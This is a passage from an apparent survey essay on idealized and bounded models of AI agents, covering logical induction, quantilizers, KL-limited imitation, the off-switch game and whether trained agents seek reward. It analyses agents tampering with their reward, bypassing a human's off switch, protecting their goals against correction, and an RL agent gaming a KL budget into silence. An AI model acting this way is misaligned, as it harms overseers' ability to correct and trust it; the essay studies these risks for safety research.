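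The agent counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it satisfies two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it from rounds in which it followed the hypothesis's recommendation. The rewards in those test rounds must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

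Let the $5 bill be worth 0.5 and the $10 bill 1. Taking the $10 always yields 1, so the agent can never collect evidence against the hypothesis "Take the $10 and get 1" and may reject it only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1 in every round. Since it may not overestimate, it must earn 1 on average, so it must take the $10 almost always. A pessimistic hypothesis that promises 0 for the $10 has no effect, because only high promises count and the agent tests them. In the market, by contrast, pessimistic traders could keep the agent away from the $10 at no cost.

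Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example $1/(n\,i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total of these allowances, which is about 12 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round.

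The allowances also show how slow learning can be. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the $5 and bids 0.5. If the third hypothesis recommends the $10, it needs a wealth of more than 0.5 to win, which it has by round 51. If the only hypothesis that recommends the $10 is tenth on the list, it takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate that much.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove several further results about such agents. If one option has an easily recognized guaranteed minimum, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. If an option pays 1 or 0 depending on a remote binary digit of π that the agent cannot predict, the agent learns to prefer it to a sure payment of 0.4 but not to one of 0.6. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other,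 but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

The agent can also handle a choice that leads to a contradiction in standard theory. Option A is worth 0.5. Option B is worth 1 if the agent's program picks A, and 0 otherwise. If a logically omniscient agent picks A, it knows that B is worth 1, and if it picks B, it knows that B is worth 0, so neither choice is optimal. The inductive agent learns to pick A almost always.

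A more worrying feature for safety is that the second condition requires this agent to try things. Suppose its ordinary work yields a reward of 0.6 per round, and a hypothesis keeps promising 0.9 for holding a piece of paper in front of the camera that reads its reward. The agent must either raise its reward estimate, which it can justify only by getting more reward, or keep testing the paper. AIXI runs such a test only if it expects to gain from it, and a bad prior can prevent the test forever. The inductive agent has no prior belief in punishment to deter it, so the conclusion that an agent will test where its reward comes from still holds here. However, the criterion does not determine when the test happens. It also considers only the reward in the current round, so the agent has no reason to prefer a form of tampering that brings more reward later.

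### Trusting a successor

An ideal expected-utility agent can rely on its later self. If the later self has the same utility function and more information, its choices are at least as good by the earlier self's standards.

An agent that relies on proofs can't reason this way. Suppose it will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor will act only after proving, from the same axioms, that an action is safe. The agent needs to prove "If these axioms prove that the action is safe, it is safe." By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. It would have to check every decision of its successor in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. The agent could accept a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be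 able to prove less than the one before.

A logical inductor gets around the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs. By the self-trust theorem, it defers to its later probabilities without having to prove them right. It also learns to believe that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms, even if that length grows extremely fast from day to day. But its probability that no proof of any length does so stays below 1.

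Logical induction therefore supports only a weaker form of the ideal agent's trust in its successors. The trust holds only in the long run and only in later stages of the same reasoning process. The theorem does not apply to a successor with a different design, or to one with accurate beliefs but different aims.

### Keeping the same goals

An ideal expected-utility agent normally protects its goals from change because it judges every possible successor by its current utility function. A successor that maximizes something else can at best do as well by that standard as one that keeps the same utility function. This is a common argument for expecting advanced agents to resist correction.

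This conclusion can't be stated for a logical inductor, because an inductor has no goals. We can add a utility function and let the inductor estimate it. The agent then can't expect its estimate for any option to rise with further thought, because its current estimate would already include the rise. That makes its estimates stable in one sense, but it does not show that the agent would protect the utility function itself. Another difficulty, raised in *Embedded Agency*, is that an agent may discover that its goal refers to things that its improved model of the world does not contain. The theory has no rule for what the agent should want in that case.

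The conclusion also cannot be stated for the inductive agent of Oesterheld and colleagues. That agent seeks the highest reward in the current round, so its criterion assigns no value to what the agent will pursue later.

### Hostile hypotheses and traders

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's mixture may contain hypotheses that are harmful to whoever uses it. Because the mixture doesn't penalize long running times, a short program in it could contain the laws and starting conditions of a universe in which intelligent beings eventually evolve. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere uses the mixture to make important decisions. They could then make the program's output match that person's observations until a crucial moment, and change it at that point to serve their own ends.

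If such a program is 5 bits longer than the honest one, it has about 3 per cent of their combined weight. It keeps this share until the crucial moment because both programs make the same predictions up to that point. Golden Handcuffs deliberately uses hypotheses that predict a disaster when some event first happens. In Christiano's scenario, the inhabitants of the simulated universe choose the event.

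Solomonoff's bound still limits the total error, since a hostile program loses weight when its prediction fails. But one wrong prediction may be enough to cause harm if it leads the agent to do something irreversible. Cole Wyeth, who defends AIXI as a basis for alignment research, at first objected that the simulated universe is a more complicated explanation than ordinary physics, and that different simulators would push the predictions in different directions. He now finds the argument plausible but considers it an unnecessarily complicated example of a bad prior that prevents exploration. Nobody has formally proved that the scenario would occur.

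A logical inductor gives such hypotheses less influence at any finite stage, because a trader has limited time each day and can't simulate a universe early on. In the limit, however, the inductor gives every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it. A hypothesis with substantial weight in the mixture therefore cannot disappear completely, and the inductor remains exposed to it.

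A trader may also be willing to lose money. Suppose a trader has honestly earned $50 and wants to push the price of a true sentence from 90 cents down to 20 on the day of an important decision. If the other traders would buy 40 shares at 20 cents, it has to sell them those shares. It receives $8, later owes $40, and so loses $32, which it can afford only once. The logical induction criterion allows this because no finite number of bad days violates it. And if the trader only wants to keep the agent away from some action, it may not have to pay anything, as in the $10 bill example.

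### Does the bounded mechanism matter?

Demski argues that Solomonoff induction misdescribes how a bounded reasoner thinks. Solomonoff's reasoner changes its mind only when it observes something, while a bounded reasoner also does so by thinking, sometimes without becoming certain of any new fact. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended such changes as rational under the name "radical probabilism". A logical inductor can change its mind in this way. A price can move from 60 to 70 cents on a day when no relevant theorem appears, because some traders have had more time to calculate.

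Wyeth thinks Demski is probably right about this but does not count it as an objection to AIXI. He replies that any practical approximation has to deal with limited computation, and that AIXI is valuable as the limit these approximations approach. He doubts that the particular way they do so will be essential to understanding early superintelligent systems, except perhaps where those systems improve themselves. He is enthusiastic about logical induction but not convinced that it will last.

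Wyeth has a good case for prediction, because the inductor's relation to Solomonoff's mixture in the limit shows that removing logical omniscience does not discard what the mixture can learn. I find his doubt harder to accept for action. The market and the auction are both computable, and neither is logically omniscient. Yet without forced exploration, an agent using the market can take the $5 forever, while one using the auction learns to take the $10. Whether an agent ever tries an action it currently thinks is bad therefore depends on the mechanism, and tampering with its reward may be such an action. *Embedded Agency* objects more broadly that agents inside their environment face problems "different in kind" from the one AIXI solves, so a better approximation to AIXI would not solve them.

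A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a post that presents part of the same survey, makes a similar complaint about logical induction. Theories of this type use an impractical rule to choose among all practical strategies. Solomonoff's mixture combines computable predictors but is uncomputable, and the logical induction algorithm combines polynomial-time traders but takes longer than polynomial time. The commenter argues that such a theory can't explain why a practical strategy works well, and points out that nobody plays good chess by consulting all possible players. Another commenter cites chess programs that use a limited minimax search as a counterexample.

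Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, their agent has the same limitation. If it covers every hypothesis that a program can compute within some time limit, it cannot run within that limit itself. But they also prove that it needs to exceed the limit only by a factor that grows as slowly as the designer likes. In their theory, the ideal agent's running time can therefore grow almost as slowly as that of the strategies it judges. It can still learn very slowly, as the wait of 3 × 10²¹ rounds shows.

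## Agents that do not optimize exactly

The auction-based agent is not logically omniscient, but it still follows the highest bid in every round. Exact optimization is a separate assumption, and an agent can depart from it in several ways. It might stay close to some default behavior, or accept the first option that is good enough. Bounded optimality doesn't determine which of these an agent should do, since it only requires the designer to choose the best program the machine can run. The choice matters for safety because these agents differ greatly in how they treat a rare, harmful action with a high score.

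### A price on leaving the default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from a default policy $p_0$, which describes how the agent would act without weighing up its options. The agent chooses a new policy $p$ to maximize

$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x)\;-\;\lambda\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the KL divergence of the new policy from the default, in bits, and $\lambda$ is the price per bit. (Ortega and Braun use natural logarithms and write the price as $1/\beta$.)

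An agent that would by default pick one of four routes at random needs 2 bits of effort to settle on one of them. The total is the same if it first narrows the choice to two routes and then to one, at 1 bit per step. Ortega and Braun prove that if effort depends only on probabilities and is greater for rarer events, only a logarithm makes the effort of successive steps add up in this way. They also give a physical reason, which is that setting a bit in a physical device takes work, just as pushing a gas molecule into one half of its box does.

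To find the best policy, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another. At the optimum this must leave the total unchanged, or else a move in one of the two directions would improve it. The quantity $U(x) - \lambda\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$ must therefore be the same for every action. Solving for $p(x)$ gives

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,2^{U(x)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the price is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action. If the price is very high, it keeps to its default.

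The delivery robot from the first section had to choose between a bridge that might jam and a long road worth 6. Suppose its default is to toss a coin. The table shows how often it takes the bridge.

| Chance of a jam | Bridge's expected utility | Price of 1 per bit | Price of 0.1 per bit | Ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7 | 67% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.13 | 6.1 | 52% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.14 | 5.8 | 47% | 20% | 0% |
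| 0.20 | 4 | 20% | 0.0001% | 0% |

Going from 0.13 to 0.14 reverses the ideal robot's choice, but it barely affects a robot that pays 1 per bit.

One objection to models of this kind is that maximizing utility minus a penalty is harder than maximizing utility alone, so a limited agent couldn't do it. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent doesn't have to solve this problem. It draws options at random, keeps the best one so far, and stops when its resources run out. An outside observer can describe the resulting choices with the formula, where more draws correspond to a smaller weight on the penalty.

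The model drops exact optimization but still assumes logical omniscience. It penalizes the agent for how far it moves from its default, not for how long it computes. If the default is a coin toss, the penalty for deciding whether a ticket number is prime is at most 1 bit, even if the number has seven thousand digits instead of seven. Ortega and Braun leave the connection with running time and memory to future work.

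### Sampling from the best part of the default

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that samples from the best fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the best action. With $q = 0.01$, it ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that make up 1 per cent of the trusted distribution's probability, and samples from them. These actions become 100 times as likely as they were under the trusted distribution, and the rest are never chosen. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the quantilizer so that actions tied at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to their probabilities under the trusted distribution.

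No action's probability can therefore grow by a factor of more than $1/q$. Let $C(x)$ be the harm an action does, which may be zero but not negative. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,C(x)\;\le\;\sum_x \frac{p_0(x)}{q}\,C(x)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_x p_0(x)\,C(x)$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the default's. If the default causes a catastrophe with probability one in a million and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in ten thousand. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful, because the inequality holds for every possible $C$. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

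A penalty per bit gives no such guarantee. Suppose the default tampers with its reward one time in a million and all its ordinary actions have a utility of 0. The table shows how often different agents tamper, depending on how much utility they assign to tampering.

| Utility of tampering | Price of 1 per bit | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best of 100 random draws | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% |
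| 20 | 51% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% |

With a penalty of 1 per bit, every additional point of utility doubles the odds of tampering, so a large enough gain overcomes any fixed penalty. The quantilizer considers only an action's rank and ignores how much better it is. Taking the best of 100 draws also limits the risk, because the agent can't choose an action it has not drawn. Ortega and Braun prove only that the exponential formula and random search converge as the number of draws grows. With 100 draws, the two can give a rare action very different probabilities.

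The limit of $1/q$ also applies to good actions. If the default finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ finds one at most 10 per cent of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure, and assesses shortening the agent's planning horizon more favourably.

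The guarantee also depends on whether the agent samples whole plans or individual steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires three particular steps in a row, and the default takes each one 1 per cent of the time, so its risk is one in a million. With $q = 0.01$, a quantilizer that samples whole plans has a risk of at most one in ten thousand. But if it samples each step separately, and the harmful step ranks highest every time, it takes all three steps with certainty.

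### An imitation in place of the trusted policy

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. For most tasks, nobody can write down how likely a careful person would be to take each action. The usual substitute is a model trained to imitate people. Developers already use one when they train language models, rewarding the model for good answers and penalizing it for KL divergence from a base model that only predicts text. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same exponential formula for this kind of training, with the base model as the default.

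*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is risky to keep an agent close to an imitation of a trusted person instead of the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but the imitation presses it with probability 1 in 1,000. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, since the person's KL divergence from it is only 0.0014 bits. But an agent allowed to diverge from the imitation by 10 bits can press the button with certainty, because that policy diverges from the imitation by only $\log_2 1{,}000$, or 9.97 bits. The agent's divergence from the person is then infinite, because the person never presses the button. Limiting an agent's divergence from an accurate imitation therefore does not limit its divergence from the person.

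Cohen and colleagues prove their results for limits on KL divergence, but a quantilizer has the same problem. With $q = 0.01$, it could press the button one time in ten. Its risk is still at most $1/q$ times the imitation's risk, but it can be more than $1/q$ times the person's.

More data would correct the imitation in familiar situations, but the main theorem concerns unfamiliar ones. It assumes an ideal imitation that uses Solomonoff's universal mixture to predict people. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened.

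1. For every hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, there is another that agrees with it until $E$ happens and then predicts a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second hypothesis needs only $\Delta$ more bits, enough to describe $E$, the reward and a search for such a policy. Its weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first, and past data cannot change this ratio, because $E$ has never happened.
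3. When $E$ happens, the imitation therefore gives a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to the high-reward behavior. The agent can switch to it for at most $\Delta$ bits, and this one payment covers the rest of its life.

Golden Handcuffs used hypotheses of this type to make an agent more cautious. Here they allow the agent to do something that never appears in its trusted examples. If $\Delta$ is 40 bits and the agent takes a million actions, the switch accounts for an average of 0.00004 bits per action, so a per-action limit that looks strict may not prevent the switch.

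A longer training history helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy is attainable. To conclude that such a policy is harmful, we must also assume that nearly maximal reward requires something like taking control of the reward process, and that the agent can work this out.

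### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a trained agent would exploit an imitation in this way. They had Mixtral, an openly available language model, continue a conversation between a teacher and a student by writing the student's lines, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received more reward for higher scores. Over each conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats, about 14 or 29 bits.

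The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and shorter turns left room for more of them. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted silence as the likely continuation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it used nearly all its budget on silence but could not keep the conversation silent throughout.

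When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the teacher played by the untrained Mixtral to the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent of cases and to the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. A limit on average divergence per token would therefore be misleading.

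A policy with a budget of 10 nats can always do something that the base model does in only 1 of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent in reply to remarks like the student's. They are judging the training text without having counted such cases, and Mixtral learned from text in general rather than from a trusted group of teachers. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the whole theory. Silence was a simple behavior, but not because it maximized reward, and the agent was far too weak to seize control of anything. The experiment does support the part of the argument in which an agent uses some of its budget once to switch an imitation to a simple, unhelpful pattern.

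The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitation, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. Suppose one hypothesis about the trusted person assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 to working, waiting and tampering, and another assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitation then works with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3, never tampers, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitation gives no action a higher probability than the person would, so an agent that stays close to the imitation stays at least as close to the person.

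The method is as impractical as Solomonoff's mixture. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several trained models might replace the hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

### Which agents still keep their options open

Turner and colleagues proved that most rearrangements of a reward function make it optimal to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with a weaker condition.

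A rule that chooses outcomes based on a parameter, such as a utility function, is retargetable from a small set of outcomes $A$ to a larger set $B$ if some fixed rearrangement of the parameter turns every case in which the rule favours $A$ into one in which it favours $B$. If $n$ such rearrangements exist and never produce the same version of the parameter twice, then at least $n$ times as many versions favour $B$ as favour $A$. This is because each version that favours $A$ can be rearranged into $n$ versions that favour $B$, none of which can be reached from any other version that favours $A$.

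In the earlier example with shutdown and three rooms, a maximizer chose a room under 18 of the 24 ways of assigning utilities. This fits the theorem, because swapping the utility of shutdown with that of each room gives three rearrangements, so the maximizer must choose a room at least three times as often as shutdown.

The same count is possible for other rules, such as that of a satisficer, which accepts any outcome whose utility reaches some threshold. To decide whether a rule favours shutdown or the rooms, we compare its probability of choosing shutdown with its total probability of choosing any of the rooms, and take whichever is higher.

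| Rule | Favours shutdown | Equal | Favours the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Satisficer, two outcomes good enough, picks one at random | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Satisficer, three outcomes good enough, considers shutdown first | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5, default equally likely to choose each outcome | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5, default shuts down 97% of the time and enters each room 1% | 24 | 0 | 0 |
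| Picks one of the four outcomes at random | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Picks "off" or "on" at random | 0 | 24 | 0 |

The satisficer that picks at random meets the condition, but the one that considers shutdown first does not, because it accepts shutdown whenever shutdown is good enough. Whether the quantilizer meets the condition depends on the default. If the default nearly always shuts down, the three rooms account for only 3 per cent of its probability, so they can't fill the top half. If $q$ is reduced to 0.01, one room is enough to fill the top part, and the quantilizer makes the same choices as the maximizer.

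The random chooser shows how little the theorem requires. It ignores utility, but in every case it is more likely to choose a room because there are more of them. The result also depends on what the agent randomizes over. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. An agent that picks randomly between "off" and "on" has no tendency toward either.

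The conclusion about keeping options open therefore extends beyond perfect agents, but it is weaker for imperfect ones because it depends on the default or on the order in which the agent considers its options. A designer who controls these can reverse the conclusion.

Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. Their example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore many rooms. An early learning program called DQN never got out of the first room, so no change of reward could redirect it to the others. A program that explores better can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword earns more reward than a key in the first room. It seems plausible that usefulness and retargetability go together, since people want systems they can direct to many tasks. But Turner and Tadepalli say that extending this argument from the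 game to power over people is speculation.

### Deferring to a person with an off switch

So far, safety has depended on the default. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead seek it in the agent's uncertainty about its goal. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action immediately, bypassing the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the human, and the robot being off is worth 0.

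If the human knows $U$ and chooses rationally, she allows the action only when $U$ is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of $\max(U,0)$, which can't be less than the value of either alternative:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the cases where $U$ is negative. Compared with switching off, it keeps the cases where $U$ is positive. The gain over the better alternative is the smaller of these two benefits:

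$$\Delta = \min\big\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\big\}$$

The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive or negative. Suppose $U$ is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 8, so the gain $\Delta$ is 4.

This reverses the conclusion that an optimal agent usually avoids shutdown. The robot still optimizes exactly, and the reversal comes from its goal and the human's knowledge. The robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning that could switch it off, because whether lightning strikes does not depend on $U$.

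### When the human makes mistakes

Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability $e$, whatever the value of $U$. In the example, waiting is worth

$$0.8\times 10\,(1-e) - 0.2\times 20\,e = 8 - 12e$$

Acting at once is still worth 4, so the robot waits only if $e$ is below one third. As the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Probability of harm, as the robot sees it | Gain from waiting if the human is perfect | Error rate above which the robot bypasses her |
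|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 33% |
| 5% | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.2% |

A robot that learns more about what people want becomes less willing to let them stop it. This is reasonable if the robot's beliefs are accurate. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger $\beta$ means she makes more mistakes. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, waiting is worth 5.37 if $\beta$ is 10, so the robot defers. If $\beta$ is 20, waiting is worth 3.90, slightly less than acting, so the robot acts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs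 and patterns of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Asking may also take up the human's time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that if asking carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even if the human is perfect. In the third row of the table, a robot that is 99 per cent sure also never asks if the penalty is above 0.2.

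### When the robot's beliefs are approximate

Benavoli and colleagues also tested robots that could not calculate their beliefs exactly. In each of 1,000 simulations, they generated a human's utility function at random and gave the robot 30 noisy examples of her preferences. The robot then estimated her utility with one of four methods. Three methods kept some measure of uncertainty, and robots using them sometimes deferred, with only small differences between the methods. The fourth produced a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, and the robot using it never deferred.

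In the two-value example, a robot that keeps only the most likely value believes that $U$ is 10. It then values acting at 10 and waiting at $10(1-e)$, so any chance of a human mistake makes waiting look worse. Rough uncertainty is enough to avoid this, but the simulations all gave the robot a broadly correct model of how people form preferences, so they do not show what happens if that model is wrong.

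Suppose the true probability of harm is 20 per cent, but the robot puts it at 0.1 per cent, and the human errs 1 per cent of the time. The robot bypasses her, since at its estimate it would wait only if her error rate were no more than 0.2 per cent (last row of the table). She gets 4 on average, when she would have got 7.88 if the robot had waited. The robot is most likely to rule out correction when it has seriously underestimated the probability of harm, which is when correction would help most.

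Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

Their model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. They point out that otherwise the robot might disable the switch, learn about $U$ elsewhere, and then decide. If another source reveals $U$ perfectly, this plan is worth 8 in the original example, while waiting for a human who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 6.8. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both the information the robot can get and the accuracy of its beliefs.

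### Deference without exact optimization

The off-switch result relies on the robot always taking the best option, even if it is only slightly better. Suppose the human never makes a mistake and the robot thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of harm. Waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.7. A maximizer always waits. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 accepts both options, and if it picks between them at random, it bypasses the human half the time. An agent that is penalized 1 unit of value for each bit by which its choice probabilities depart from an even split among its three options waits 53 per cent of the time and bypasses the human 47 per cent of the time.

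Here exact optimization makes the agent safer, and relaxing it weakens the conclusion. A quantilizer with a trustworthy default is safer than these two, because it never bypasses the human if the default never does.

Dropping expected utility can also undermine deference. If the human is perfect, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of $U$, so an agent whose rule always prefers such an option will defer. If she makes mistakes, whether the agent defers can depend on its decision rule. In the earlier example with a 20 per cent risk of harm, suppose the robot knows only that the human's error rate is somewhere between 0 and 40 per cent. An expected-utility agent that considers all these rates equally likely uses the average of 20 per cent, values waiting at 5.6 and defers. A cautious agent that judges each option by its worst case values waiting at 3.2. Acting is worth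 4 whatever the error rate, so this agent's caution about human error leads it to bypass the human.

Benavoli and colleagues drop a different assumption of the standard theory, that people can rank any two options. A shop assistant might care about both cost and fairness to customers, and be unable to say which of two refunds is better. If the robot's designers force her to choose, she may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat this inconsistency as error and become less willing to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't compare two options.

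One proposal for shutdown is to give the instruction absolute priority instead of a large but finite value. If a robot loses 1,000 points for ignoring the instruction, it will ignore it for a task worth 1,001. With absolute priority, no task is valuable enough to justify ignoring it. But this creates a problem if the robot is uncertain whether it will obey. A robot that maximizes its probability of obeying first and the value of its task second would give up the whole task to raise that probability by one in a billion, so it might never get any work done.

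## Trained language-model agents and the reward conclusion

Unlike the robots and quantilizers of the last section, a language-model agent has no objective that someone wrote down. Developers train a network to predict text, then give it tasks and tools and score the results with a grader, such as a set of tests or another model. Reinforcement learning changes the network's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In most deployed systems, the weights then stay fixed and the agent receives no reward. The argument about reward intervention assumed an agent that maximizes reward, so it doesn't obviously apply here.

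### Do trained agents approach AIXI?

The core team of AIXI Labs is Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. Its programme is based on the belief that reinforcement-learning agents with long horizons that keep learning "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. In its launch announcement, AIXI Labs argues that today's systems already look more like AIXI than like textbook reinforcement learning, which ignores irreversible mistakes. A reply on its behalf calls language models the best approximation of AIXI known so far.

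The founders say this claim needs to be made more rigorous, and they are unsure about the route and how closely real systems will follow it. They don't know how to model an agent that is part of the world and reasons about itself as it improves, or how limits on computation affect the preference for simple explanations. They also leave open how an ideal predictor should normalize its probabilities. Normalization alone determined whether negative rewards would make an agent seek its own death, so calling an agent "some version of AIXI" leaves much of its behavior unspecified.

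AIXI Labs wants to make the case for extinction risk more rigorous, partly by training models that misbehave in the ways the theory predicts. It also wants to apply safety measures from cautious variants of AIXI, such as Michael Cohen's, to language-model agents. It does not plan to make language models more like AIXI and may argue against doing so. Wyeth's fallback position, which he calls the "modest stance," is that AIXI is the smallest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. That could be true even if no real system ever converges to AIXI.

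A commenter on the announcement separates two claims. The first is that somebody can define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI. This is plausible, and Catt and colleagues proved something like it when they showed that Self-AIXI's estimates of action values converge to AIXI's. The second is that the systems engineers actually build, with the training methods they use, follow such a sequence. The commenter sees little reason to believe this. Engineers pick the next system because it is useful, and a theorem about a different sequence doesn't constrain their choice.

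### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, who also proved the theorems about optimal policies and power, made the best-known objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It starts from what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the network takes action $a$ after history $h$, receives reward $R$, and changes its weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

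Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the probability the network gave to the action, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient is the direction in which the action becomes more likely, and the reward scales the step. This update does not require the network to represent $R$ or have it as a goal.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Suppose binning the trash earns a reward of 1, pressing the button itself would earn the robot 100, and the robot does this by chance once in a million episodes. In 10,000 episodes of training, the probability that it ever presses the button is about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the reward of 100 never enters the formula and has no effect on the robot. AIXI, by contrast, would compare the two rewards as soon as its hypotheses predicted them. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy usually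 assume that the learner keeps trying every action, but a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

Turner disputes the common reply that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that want it, arguing that training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If a maze's goal is the only red object, rewarding an agent for reaching the goal also rewards it for reaching something red. Likewise, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but people do not spend their lives maximizing it.

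Turner then supposes that the robot has come to care about trash in bins and understands the button. Pressing it would make the robot care about the button instead, and less trash would end up in bins, so the robot leaves the button alone. Turner is using the conclusion that ideal agents protect their goals against the conclusion that they seize their reward. But in a footnote he includes Quintin Pope's remark that such a robot might take control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its goals. An observer would then see the robot intervene on its reward even though it doesn't care about reward.

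Turner limited the essay to methods like the one above and had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. A language model has already been trained on text about reward, cheating on tests, and AI systems that seek reward and cheat, so further training can reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it. Even in 2022 he noted that training on many kinds of task might favour thoughts about reward, because they help with tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets.

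### Wyeth's replies

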